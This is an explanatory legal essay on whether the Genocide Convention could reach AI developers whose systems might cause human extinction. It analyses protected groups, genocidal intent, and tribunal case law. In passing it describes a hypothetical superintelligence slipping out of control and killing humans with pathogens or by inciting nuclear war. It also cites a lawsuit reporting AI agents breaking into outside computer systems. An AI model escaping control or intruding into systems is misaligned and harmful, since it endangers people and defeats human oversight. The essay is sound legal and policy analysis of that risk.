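# Could the Genocide Convention Be Used Against Developers of Dangerous AI? The Legal Arguments and Their Weaknesses

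## The Genocide Convention and the claim against AI developers

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention, a treaty, on 9 December 1948. It defines genocide, lists several related acts that are also crimes, and obliges the states that have joined it to prevent and punish genocide. Its drafters were thinking of the Nazi murder of Europe's Jews, and the cases that courts have heard under it concern violence by people against other people.

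AI is relevant to the Genocide Convention because some of the people who build it say that it may kill everyone. They mostly mean superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP article published by Prothom Alo, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described how this might happen. Humans get in the way of the goals of a system that has slipped out of control, and it spreads new pathogens or talks people into a nuclear war. Russell stressed that current systems are not the worry. Every nation and every religion would perish along with its members, so it is easy to call this genocide, but the Convention is much harder to apply, mostly because of a few phrases written in the 1940s.

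### Where the treaty came from

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who escaped from Poland in 1939 and lost forty-nine relatives in the Holocaust, coined the word "genocide" from the Greek *genos*, a people or social group, and the Latin ending for killing. He published it in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), a book built on nearly four hundred pages of Nazi decrees. His original concept included both a plan and an aim. O'Brien, in *Reading Lemkin Today*, an essay on the treaty's origins, quotes his definition of genocide as a "coordinated plan of different actions" against the foundations of a national group's life, "with the aim of annihilating the groups themselves".

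Lemkin's rival Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer at Cambridge, thought the law should protect individuals rather than groups. He preferred to call mass extermination a "crime against humanity". His idea prevailed at the Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leaders, where the judgment dealt with crimes against humanity and did not mention genocide. His category at first seems a more natural fit for a disaster in which a machine kills everyone, regardless of nationality or religion.

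But Lemkin kept lobbying. In December 1946, about ten weeks after the Nuremberg judgment, the General Assembly passed Resolution 96(I), which affirmed that genocide is a crime under international law and called for a draft treaty. The resolution spoke of "racial, religious, political and other groups". Over the next two years, negotiators removed political groups and the open-ended "other groups" from the list. The Convention entered into force in January 1951.

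Courts then made almost no use of the Convention for forty years. O'Brien counts only three cases in which international tribunals have found genocide: Rwanda, Srebrenica in Bosnia, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. National courts have also convicted people of genocide. In all three international cases, the killing was over before the trials began, so they are a poor model for handling a danger that would leave nobody to hold a trial.

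### What the articles do

Six of the Convention's nineteen articles matter here.

In Article I, the parties confirm that genocide is a crime in peace as well as in war, and they "undertake to prevent and to punish" it. This undertaking is the source of the duty to prevent, which requires a state to use its available means to stop a genocide it knows is seriously threatened.

Article II defines genocide as any of five acts, if the person who commits it intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such". The Convention protects only these four kinds of group. Lawyers call the required intent special intent, or *dolus specialis*. The five acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births within the group, and forcibly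 transferring the group's children to another group.

The number of dead therefore does not determine whether there has been a genocide. A government that starves a million people through incompetence has not committed genocide, but someone who murders a handful of people as a step towards wiping out their ethnic group may well have.

Article III of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023), an anniversary edition of the text, lists five crimes: genocide, conspiracy to commit it, "direct and public incitement" to commit it, attempt, and complicity. Conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit genocide, and incitement are inchoate offences, meaning that they are complete before the intended harm happens. A person who publicly urges a crowd to exterminate its neighbours has committed a crime even if the crowd does nothing. Attempt also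 does not require a completed genocide. Complicity is the crime of an accomplice, who helps or encourages the principal, the person who commits genocide.

Under Article IV, "constitutionally responsible rulers, public officials or private individuals" can all be guilty, whatever their rank. This includes chief executives, who are private individuals.

Under Article VI of the Convention, accused persons are tried by a court of the state where the act took place, or by an international criminal tribunal whose jurisdiction the states concerned have accepted. Under Article IX, if one state party accuses another of breaking the Convention, either can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for cases between states.

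### Two kinds of court

People often run Articles VI and IX together, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

The ICJ decides whether a state is responsible. It can declare that the state broke the treaty, order it to stop, and order reparation. It does not try individuals or send them to prison. It is also slow. By O'Brien's count, it took fourteen years to decide the case over Srebrenica, and the war had ended long before the ruling.

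Criminal courts decide whether a *person* is guilty. Most are national, but the International Criminal Court (ICC), created by the Rome Statute of 1998 and in existence since 2002, also tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Rome Statute copies the Convention's definition of genocide almost word for word. A company cannot be a defendant at the ICC or at the International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, but the people who run the company can be tried at the ICC.

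The two kinds of case also require proof of different things. A state can break the Convention by failing to prevent a genocide that none of its own officials wanted, whereas a person's conviction for genocide depends on what that person did and intended. An argument that works against a government may therefore not work against an executive.

Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States' position under the Convention is especially relevant. The Senate consented to ratification in 1986, and the country became a party in 1988 with a reservation that no state can bring it before the ICJ under Article IX unless it agrees to the case.

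### The argument in five premises

The liability argument, as the term is used here, is the claim that developing AI that may kill everyone falls under the Genocide Convention. Nobody seems to have published it in full, so it is reconstructed below in the strongest order the treaty's text allows.

1. Killing everyone destroys every protected group.
2. Developers know that their work may kill everyone.
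3. Going ahead with that knowledge amounts to the required intent.
4. Article III punishes steps taken before any killing.
5. States must act once they know of the risk.

If all five hold, prosecutors could charge developers today, and a government that lets them continue is breaching a treaty it has signed.

Premise 1 seems simple, since killing everyone would leave no Finns and no Buddhists. But this doesn't settle whether someone who destroys everyone destroys any group "as such".

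Premise 2 has the most evidence behind it. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top American laboratories, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing in Canberra, however, told AFP that percentage estimates of doom are "absolutely unscientific". He may be right, but this is a limited defence. If an executive sincerely believes the chance is one in ten and continues, that belief is part of her state of mind, even if the grounds for the number are poor. Poorly grounded estimates do weaken the case that the danger is real, which a court would presumably also consider.

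The argument depends most on premise 3, which is the weakest of the five. A drunk driver knows he may kill a pedestrian but does not aim to. Criminal law calls this recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a result one does not seek. (Civil-law countries have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.) Article II requires an aim. A defender of premise 3 has to show that knowingly running a sufficiently terrible risk is equivalent to having an aim, or that the treaty's word "intent" is broad enough to cover both.

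The last two premises also depend, at least in part, on the intent that the definition of genocide requires. Conspiracy to commit genocide is an agreement *to commit genocide*, so the people who agree must have that intent. A joint decision to run a risk is a different sort of agreement. Premise 5 has a similar dependence because Article I obliges states to prevent genocide, which is narrower than an obligation to prevent catastrophes.

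Despite the obvious gap in the argument, someone might try this route partly because the treaty is already in force. A new convention on AI would need years of negotiation among governments that disagree about whether there is a problem. Wikipedia's article *Genocide Convention*, in a copy from March 2026, lists 153 parties to the existing treaty, about four-fifths of the members of the United Nations. The treaty also applies in peacetime and covers "private individuals", whom much of international law does not bind directly.

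The Convention also appeals to people who want to stop a developer before any harm occurs. Most criminal law applies only after someone has been harmed, which is tolerable for murder but useless against extinction. Article III is one of the few provisions in international criminal law under which a crime can be complete before anyone has died. The word "genocide" adds to the appeal, because calling a project reckless invites a debate about safety margins, while calling it genocide puts it beyond any weighing of risks and benefits. These are reasons to want the argument to succeed, but they are not evidence that it does.

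### Who has said anything like this

No court has considered the liability argument, and there appears to be no filing or full-length article that makes it. Someone may have made it privately in a letter to the ICC's prosecutor, since anyone can request an investigation and such letters need not become public. Several related claims have been made publicly, each of which shares a premise or two with the argument but relies on different law.

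The closest case in spirit is a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in San Francisco in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with that year's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems. It then argues premise 2 by quoting the companies' executives to show that they expect possible devastation, up to "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". The claim is based on a California statute on unfair business practices. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*, the groups want the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models, and their lawyer Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, called the companies'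 conduct a public nuisance. An unfair-competition claim does not require proof of intent to destroy anyone, so the plaintiffs do not need premise 3.

An older suit, from 2023, was mainly about privacy. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of taking personal data to train its products and also said the company posed a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI sued for allegedly using "stolen private information"*.

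Criminal liability under international law has come up in litigation over the military use of AI. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights & Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), a submission by outside groups in Anthropic's case against the US Department of War, alleges that the department has used Anthropic's technology to violate international law. The Center for Constitutional Rights says that, on the brief's account, the company, its officers and American officials risk prosecution at home, abroad and possibly before international courts. These are advocates' allegations, and they concern war crimes rather than genocide. The reasoning is conventional, though, because it involves identifiable victims, a military that attacks them and a supplier that provides the tools, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

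Scholars have written about states' duty to reduce extinction risk from AI and about AI's bearing on the Genocide Convention, but they have not combined the two. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, which is very close to premise 5. They base this obligation not on the Genocide Convention but on the right to life in human rights law and the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction in the face of grave harm. Anand's *Of Code and Consequence* does discuss AI and the Convention together, but it concerns the law on incitement to genocide and how AI in defence technology may make that law harder to enforce. The genocide it considers is still one committed by people against a group.

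The popular versions are blunter. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* asks why executives who say their product could end the world are not arrested, and suggests "terrorist threats" as the charge. Kayyem (2026), a former US homeland security official, wrote that tools exist "to criminally punish those who threaten our right to stay alive". In Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them*, the economist Dean Baker asks readers to forget about extinction and calls for executives to face ordinary criminal liability for harms such as hacked traffic lights and falsified drug trials. Despite the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport ends by endorsing a boycott and wondering whether Congress might follow.

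*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, a post on an online forum, proposes that society shun those who work on human-level AI, as it shuns other evil-doers, rather than prosecute them. Commenters elsewhere use the word genocide about AI companies, usually as an insult and without citing any article of the Convention. The campaigner Holly Elmore has invoked Nuremberg by analogy, and other writers have proposed new crimes, omnicide and postericide, to cover the endangering of humanity as a whole. The proposals for new crimes are mild evidence against the liability argument, because people seldom draft a new crime when they think an existing one will do.

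### Four cases

Responsibility under the Convention depends on what a particular person meant and did, or on what a particular state knew and could do, so discussing "AI developers" in general obscures important differences. Dividing the claim into four cases keeps these questions separate.

Case A is an executive who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 per cent and continues her work, hoping that it will not. She takes no satisfaction in the prospect and would eliminate the risk if she could. Her estimate is realistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post, quoted by Newport, that he puts the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. She is the person the liability argument most needs to cover. She fits premise 2 fully, so the argument for her liability depends on premise 3.

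Case B is an advocate who argues in books and on stage that AI should replace humanity, and who regards the end of the human species as progress. He may have the aim that the executive lacks, or something like it, but he may never have trained a model. It is also unclear whether a wish for everyone to be replaced by machines is directed at any protected group. His case also raises the question of when a public opinion becomes incitement.

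In case C, a company supplies a model to a force that is destroying an ethnic group, and the force uses it to pick targets or find people in hiding. The victims are a protected group and the killers have special intent, so the only open questions are what the company knew, when it knew it, and how much its product helped. The case is unrelated to human extinction, but it shows how the Convention applies when AI is involved and the treaty's terms fit.

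Case D is a government that has been warned about dangerous AI but does not regulate it. It builds none of its own and intends no harm. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for global rules in September 2026, and that Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". The governments present would struggle to claim that they had not been warned. However, Article I obliges them to prevent only genocide, and whether the danger they heard about would be genocide is a separate question.

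## Whether humanity as a whole is a protected group

Premise 1 (killing everyone destroys every protected group) is obviously true as a claim about who would die. But the definition of genocide requires intent to destroy a group "as such", and a person could destroy every nation on Earth without intending anything about nations.

If premise 1 fails, the argument fails even if the later premises are true. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), on Bosnia's case against Serbia, shows that the definition in Article II also governs claims of conspiracy, complicity and failure to prevent.

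### Four kinds of group and no others

The list in Article II is closed, and the negotiators knew what they were leaving out when they dropped political groups. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up to try crimes from the Balkan wars, went back over the negotiations in the appeal judgment in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milomir Stakic* (2006). The Assembly's Sixth Committee, which prepared the final text, sided with countries that wanted to protect only "definite groups distinguished from other groups" by well-established and immutable criteria. Political allegiance did not qualify. (People can change their religion too, but the drafters kept religion.)

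Humanity is hard to treat as a group "distinguished from other groups", because no human being is outside it. Each of the four kinds of group on the list divides people from one another. The Rwanda tribunal's 1998 *Akayesu* judgment, in a passage that the Palestinian rights organisation Al-Haq (2025) quotes, described a national group as people "perceived to share a legal bond based on common citizenship". Humanity has no common citizenship or religion. Nor does the phrase "the human race" make humanity a racial group in the Convention's sense, because the drafters meant the racial divisions that the Nazis had drawn between people.

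Critics who think the Convention protects too few groups have not generally argued that it should protect everyone. O'Brien reports the criticism that the law excludes groups threatened for reasons other than nationality, race, ethnicity or religion. Minakov (2026), in *Rethinking the Protected Object of Genocide*, contrasts the Convention's demographic groups with Lemkin's broader idea that genocide destroys a people's "national pattern", including the culture passed between generations. Accepting either criticism would widen the protection of particular communities, but it would not make humanity as a whole a community of that kind.

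### The argument that everyone includes every group

A defender of premise 1 can concede all of this. She doesn't need humanity to be a listed group if an attack on everyone is also an attack on the Finns, the Buddhists, and every other group that is listed.

Article II does not limit genocide to attacks on one group at a time. At Nuremberg, the British prosecutor Hartley Shawcross said that the Nazis had not restricted genocide to Jews and Roma but had also applied it, in different forms, to Yugoslavs, Norwegians and the people of the Low Countries, always with the same long-term aim.

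Killing everyone would also meet the requirement on how much of a group must be targeted, wherever a court sets the threshold. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that the intent must cover at least a substantial part of the group, meaning a part significant enough for its loss to affect the whole. The court found that genocide took place at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over seven thousand Muslim men. The enclave's Muslim population had been about forty thousand before it fell, a small percentage of Bosnia's Muslims.

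The defender can also point out that the judges separated intent from motive. A man who exterminates a people to take its land is as guilty as one who does it out of hatred. By the same reasoning, the defender can argue, it should not matter that a person who wants to kill everyone has nothing against Finns in particular. He knows that Finns exist, and his plan cannot succeed while any of them are alive.

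Her best point is that the opposite view leads to an absurd result. A man who destroyed every nation except one would have committed genocide nearly two hundred times. If he then destroyed the last nation too, it would be bizarre to say that he had committed no genocide at all. Lemkin's explanation of why the crime is so serious also seems to support her. As the ICTY judges recalled, he thought that the world loses the "future contributions" of each people destroyed, and killing everyone would end all such contributions.

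One answer to the story about the last nation is that the man is guilty of genocide against all of the nations, including the last, since he went down a list and targeted each one for being that nation. A woman who releases something that kills anyone with lungs leaves the same empty planet, but she has not selected a nation or a religion. The difference between them is how they chose their victims, not how many people they killed.

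It is still strange that one of them might legally be a *génocidaire* and not the other, but the Convention already produces results like this. A government that murders all its political opponents, purely for their politics, has not committed genocide. Schabas's *Genocide in International Law* explains the narrow definition as a consequence of the extraordinary obligations that states take on to prevent and punish the crime. Those obligations would be much broader if they covered every mass killing, whatever the reason for it.

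A criminal court would also have little freedom to fill the gap. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, ICC judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. The argument that it would be odd to exclude humanity as a whole relies on analogy.

### Why "non-Serbs" did not count

Prosecutors have tried once before to define a protected group very broadly on appeal, in the case of Milomir Stakić. He was the leading Bosnian Serb politician in the municipality of Prijedor, where Serb forces persecuted and killed both Muslims and Croats in 1992. The trial judges considered the Muslims and the Croats separately and acquitted him of genocide, though they convicted him of extermination and other crimes. The prosecution argued that they should have treated the victims as a single group, the "non-Serbs".

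Prijedor had relatively few Croats, and the trial judges had found insufficient evidence that anyone targeted them as a group. If the judges had combined the two groups, the weakness of the Croat part of the case might not have mattered.

The appeals judges refused, reasoning that someone who attacks people because they lack a certain ethnicity does not intend to destroy any particular group with an identity of its own. Eleven months later, the International Court of Justice took the same view of Bosnia's claim on behalf of the "non-Serb" population, saying that the group is "a matter of who those people are, not who they are not".

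These rulings don't quite settle the question about humanity, because "human", unlike "non-Serb", is a positive description. All the victims of an extinction would share the characteristic of being human, but that characteristic is not national, ethnical, racial or religious.

The rulings do more to weaken the defender's other argument, which treated humanity as the sum of all protected groups. The prosecution in Stakić's case had relied on a United Nations commission of experts, which suggested treating several victim groups as one larger entity. The ICTY judges accepted this only where each of the smaller groups is itself a positively defined target. So a prosecutor who wants to cover everyone by adding Finns to Buddhists to Yoruba has to prove that the accused targeted each group, which is the proof that premise 1 was supposed to make unnecessary.

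One judge, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, disagreed (ICTY 2006, case summary), and his dissent is probably the best judicial support for a wider reading. In the dissent, published alongside the judgment, he argued that the words "as such" mean only that the killer must aim at the group and not merely at the individuals in it, and do not settle what counts as a group. He thought that the non-Serbs of an area could form a group in fact if the attackers saw them that way, and perhaps if the victims did too. He also agreed with the experts that the Convention might be "a weak or even useless instrument" if it could not deal with a case of one group against everyone else.

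Even this wouldn't be enough for the liability argument. Shahabuddeen was thinking of a group A, with a national, ethnic or religious identity, that wants to destroy everyone who is not A. The attackers' ethnic criteria define the victims as a group. If an AI system kills everyone, including its developers, no human group corresponds to A. The staff of a laboratory are not an ethnic group, and it would be a stretch to say that a collection of machines is one.

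### Killing without choosing a group

The words "as such" create a second obstacle, separate from the list of protected groups. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law includes the criteria for the targeted group "as such" among the elements of the definition that appear controversial and need interpretation. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice read the phrase to require that the killer intend to destroy the group itself, in addition to choosing victims because they belong to it. Choosing victims on that basis alone would be discrimination or persecution.

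The Holocaust is the clearest example of people being killed because they belonged to a group. The historian Deborah Lipstadt wrote, in a passage O'Brien takes from the scholar Dirk Moses, that the point was "to get rid of Jews because they were Jews". The killers deported even babies and old people in wheelchairs, who could not have resisted anyone.

Nothing comparable would explain who dies in an AI catastrophe of the kind Russell described. If the executive in case A loses control of a system and it kills everyone, Finns will die because they are people, and being Finnish will make no difference. She has no wish to kill, but even if she did, a prosecutor would still have to connect that wish to a group listed in the Convention.

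Case B is closer. The advocate who wants machines to replace humanity has only written about the people he singles out, but he does single them out as humans, and he wants the human species as such to end. However, a species is not one of the four kinds of group the Convention protects.

Intent to destroy would also be hard to prove, because courts usually have to infer it from what the accused said and did towards the group. The International Court of Justice found that the victims of massive killings in several regions of Bosnia were in large majority Bosnian Muslims, which suggested systematic targeting, but it found genocide only at Srebrenica. If that pattern was not conclusive, it is hard to see what a judge could infer from victims who were a cross-section of the world's population.

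No court has tried someone who set out to kill all human beings. A judge might hold that such a person, knowing that humanity consists of peoples, intends to destroy each of them. The Convention's text does not clearly rule this out, and the distinction between intent and motive gives it some support, but the more natural reading of "as such" is against it. The theory would also apply only to someone who set out to kill everyone, which AI developers are not usually accused of.

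### What the World Court said about nuclear weapons

The nearest thing to a ruling on technology that could end civilisation is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). An advisory opinion answers a question from a United Nations body and does not bind states. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and some states argued that the prohibition of genocide was among the rules that applied.

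Their argument closely resembles the liability argument and has three steps. Nuclear weapons would cause an enormous number of deaths. The victims could, in certain cases, include people of a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group. And if the user had ignored the weapons' well-known effects, a court could infer an intention to destroy such groups.

The judges did not accept this as a general proposition. They wrote that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant if using the weapons involved the required intent "towards a group as such", which could be determined only from the circumstances of each case. (The French text is a little more pointed, requiring intent *dirigé contre un groupe*, directed against a group.) A nuclear attack can therefore be genocide, but not merely because it is nuclear or kills vast numbers of people.

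Later in the same opinion, the judges wrote that nuclear weapons "have the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but they drew no conclusion about genocide from this. They thought the most directly relevant law was the law on the use of force and the conduct of war, together with any treaties specifically about nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had not called the use of nuclear weapons genocide, Lemkin's category, either. In a series of resolutions between 1961 and 1991, it had declared that their use would be "a crime against humanity", the category Lauterpacht had advocated.

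The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens premise 1, because intent towards a group is easier to prove for a nuclear attack than for training an AI system. A state that fires a missile chooses a target, normally another country, whose citizens are a national group in the sense of the *Akayesu* judgment. A prosecutor might well find war plans or speeches showing that the leaders wanted to destroy that nation. A company that trains a model has no target country. If the judges would not presume intent towards a group from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, they would have less reason to presume it from the decision to train an AI system.

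A supporter of the liability argument can fairly reply that the judges never ruled out indifference to known effects as evidence of intent, and that they were answering an abstract question without any facts before them. But the judges left open only the possibility of proving an aim at a particular group, and an AI developer's indifference usually extends to everyone.

### Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, and historians commonly estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people died, out of a population of roughly 8 million. Most of the dead belonged to the Khmer majority, as did most of the people responsible. People usually call the whole episode "the Cambodian genocide".

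The legal result was much narrower. In November 2018 a special court of Cambodian and international judges convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against minorities. It convicted Nuon Chea, the movement's second-in-command, of genocide against the Cham, who are mostly Muslim, and the Vietnamese. It convicted Khieu Samphan, the former head of state, of genocide against the Vietnamese only. The court treated the regime's crimes against the Khmer majority mainly as crimes against humanity.

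The Khmer Rouge killed most of its Khmer victims as supposed class enemies, traitors or remnants of the old government. These are political categories, and the negotiators of 1948 had left political groups out of the Genocide Convention. The regime's willingness to see a large fraction of its own nation die did not bring these killings under the Convention.

Some writers argue that the regime's killing of Khmer was genocide, which they call "autogenocide". The Khmer are a national group, the regime killed a substantial part of them, and Article II does not require the killers to come from outside the group. The 2018 judgment did not refute this argument, because the prosecution had not charged genocide against the Khmer. Cambodia is therefore weaker authority than people sometimes suppose. The charges show what lawyers thought they could prove after one of the worst mass killings of the century,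 and the lawyers did not try to prove that destroying a large part of a population amounts to destroying it as a national group.

The case is awkward to apply to AI because the judges convicted for genocide only over the killing of groups that the regime had singled out, and used other law for the rest of the slaughter. If an AI catastrophe affected everyone alike, the same approach would give judges no basis for a genocide conviction.

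### Omnicide as a different crime

The philosopher Émile Torres defines omnicide as the intentional destruction of humanity and wants international law to recognise it as a crime in its own right. Torres holds that omnicide differs in several important ways from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and is not a special case of either.

The cases on genocide support at least part of this. Genocide singles out some people from the rest of humanity, which omnicide does not do. The harms also differ. When Lemkin wrote about lost contributions, he was describing a surviving world made poorer by the loss of a people's music and law. Extinction would leave no such world. That surely makes omnicide worse than genocide, but it can still be a different crime. Torres's definition also requires intention, so even if it were adopted, it would not obviously cover the executive in case A.

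### A pathogen aimed at one population

The group element is easy to satisfy if the target is an ethnic group rather than all of humanity. Suppose someone who wants to wipe out an ethnic group uses an AI model to design a pathogen and releases it where that group lives. The Convention protects ethnic groups, the attacker has defined this one by its members' shared ethnicity, and he intends to destroy it. His use of AI doesn't change any of this. The model's developer would be in roughly the same position as the company in case C.

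The attacker would not need a worldwide plan. The International Court of Justice accepted that a person can commit genocide by trying to destroy a group within a limited area, as long as the part he attacks is substantial. Judges may consider what he had the opportunity to do and whether the people he attacked were especially important to the group's survival.

A poor match between the pathogen and the targeted group would not give the attacker a defence either. A pathogen that worked by recognising a genetic marker would probably miss some members of the group and kill some outsiders, but the legal question is which group he meant to destroy, and an inaccurate weapon doesn't change the answer. If the pathogen then mutated and killed everyone, he would have committed genocide against the group he was targeting. The other deaths would be a consequence of that genocide, but they would not count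 as genocides of the other groups.

A pathogen could instead be designed to spare the attacker's own people and kill everyone else. The judges in Stakić's appeal disagreed about this kind of case, in which one group targets all others. On the majority's view, "everyone but us" is not a protected group, so prosecutors would have to prove an intent to destroy particular peoples, one at a time. Shahabuddeen would have let them bring a single case for all the victims together. If an attacker had killed most of humanity on explicitly ethnic grounds, a court might well agree with Shahabuddeen.

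## Intent to destroy a group, and knowingly taking a risk

Even if a court accepted premise 1 and treated the death of everyone as the destruction of every protected group, a prosecutor would still have to prove the developer's state of mind. Premise 2 is that developers know their work may kill everyone, and premise 3 is that going ahead with this knowledge amounts to the intent that Article II requires. But criminal law treats knowing that something may happen very differently from knowing that it will.

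### Four degrees of fault

Take a roofer who is stripping old tiles from a house above a busy street.

A person who aims a tile at a man he hates acts with purpose, even if he will probably miss, because he is trying to hit the man.

Suppose instead that he wants to go home early, so he tips a whole barrow of tiles onto a crowded pavement. He has nothing against the people below and would be relieved if they all escaped, but he knows that some of them almost certainly won't. Many legal systems count knowing that a result is virtually certain as a kind of intent.

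A roofer is reckless if he knows people sometimes walk past below but drops tiles over the edge without looking. He is merely negligent if it never occurs to him that anyone might be there, although a careful roofer would have checked.

The executive in case A, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 per cent and carries on, resembles the roofer who drops tiles without looking. She has thought about the danger, so she is worse than negligent, but she neither wants the deaths nor is sure they will happen.

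Courts have sometimes convicted people like her of murder, which helps a defender of premise 3. In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a Pennsylvania case from 1946, a seventeen-year-old played a version of Russian roulette on a friend and killed him on the third pull of the trigger. The state's supreme court upheld his murder conviction, although he said he had not wanted to hurt his friend. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin and killed a motorist. The judges relied on *dolus eventualis*, finding that he had foreseen that someone might die and had accepted it. If he had seriously trusted that nobody would die, his fault would have counted as a form of negligence under German law. So even under this doctrine, the executive's lawyers could argue that her hopes amounted to that kind of trust.

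Genocide, however, has two mental elements, while murder has one. The law firm Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a summary of the latest judgment from the International Court of Justice, explains that each act on the Convention's list has its own mental element, and that genocide also requires a special intent to destroy the group. For killing, the judges counted conduct as intentional if the person wanted to cause death or knew that death was a "likely consequence". One chance in ten is not "likely" in ordinary English. Even if a court read the word generously enough to include it, as the Pennsylvania judges might have, the prosecutor would have proved only an intentional killing and would still have to prove special intent.

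### What the criminal tribunals require

In 1998, Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a Rwandan commune, became the first person convicted of genocide by an international court. His judges wrote that special intent "demands that the perpetrator clearly seeks to produce the act charged". Elsewhere in the judgment they wrote, much more loosely, that the offender is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy a group. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and premise 3 would be easy to defend if it were the law. But in the sentence just before it, the judges required a "clear intent to destroy", and later judges have followed the stricter wording.

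Prosecutors tried a version of premise 3 in the case of Goran Jelisić, who murdered Muslim prisoners at a camp in the Bosnian town of Brčko in 1992 and called himself "the Serbian Adolf". He pleaded guilty to war crimes and crimes against humanity but denied genocide. The prosecution argued that it was enough if he desired the group's destruction, knew his acts were destroying it, or knew they were likely to. In 2001 the appeals judges of the Yugoslav tribunal held that the perpetrator must be someone who "seeks to achieve" the destruction, a definition that fits only desire. Even the likelihood standard would not cover the executive, who does not believe destruction is likely.

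Radislav Krstić was a general in the Bosnian Serb army whose corps operated around Srebrenica. His trial judges noted in 2001 that some commentators would count an act as genocide if a group's destruction was its foreseeable or probable consequence, even if destruction was not the goal. The judges thought it unclear whether customary law had ever gone that far, and they applied the term only to acts committed with the goal of destroying a group. They still convicted him of genocide. In 2004 the appeal judges decided that Krstić had known that some of his superiors intended genocide and had let them use his troops, but had not shared their intent. They replaced the conviction with one for aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

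What Krstić knew was far more definite than anything an AI developer knows. The killing was under way, and he knew what it was for. If that knowledge could not make him guilty as a principal, an executive's awareness of a one-in-ten chance cannot make her one. (Accomplices face a different test.)

Judges at the International Court of Justice are not bound by these rulings, and Myanmar urged them to use the criminal cases with discernment rather than automatically. But Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) argues that the court has replicated the tribunals' reading of "intent to destroy". A country suing another state would therefore still have to prove this intent, just as a prosecutor would in a case against a person.

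### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

At the ICC, a prosecutor would also have to deal with Article 30, the Rome Statute's general rule on mental elements, which applies unless another provision sets a different standard. It says a person intends a consequence if she wants to bring it about, or if she knows that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The first half covers the roofer who aims at his enemy, and the second covers the one who empties his barrow onto a crowd.

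The roofer who doesn't look meets neither half of the test, because he doesn't mean to hurt anyone and knows at most that he might, not that he will. An early ICC decision in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted *dolus eventualis*. Later ICC judges rejected it, partly because the states that negotiated the statute had discussed the idea and left it out. In 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case described the standard as virtual certainty.

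Article 30 governs the killing itself, so it gives the executive a defence before the court reaches the question of groups. She believes there is a 90 per cent chance that her company's systems will not kill everyone, and she expects that in the ordinary course of events people will use them to write emails and computer code. The ICC's standard for killing is therefore harder to meet than the "likely consequence" standard that the International Court of Justice accepted, so the ICC, which tries individuals, is the worse place to bring this argument.

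The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, a supplement to the court's statute, also requires that genocidal conduct either belong to a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group or be conduct that "could itself effect such destruction". An AI system able to kill everyone would easily meet the second condition, but prosecutors would still have to prove special intent.

### What developers have said

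In 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited AI researchers in history according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The statement gives no probability and does not mention any signatory's own products, but having signed it, the three executives would find it hard to claim later that they had never considered that AI could cause human extinction.

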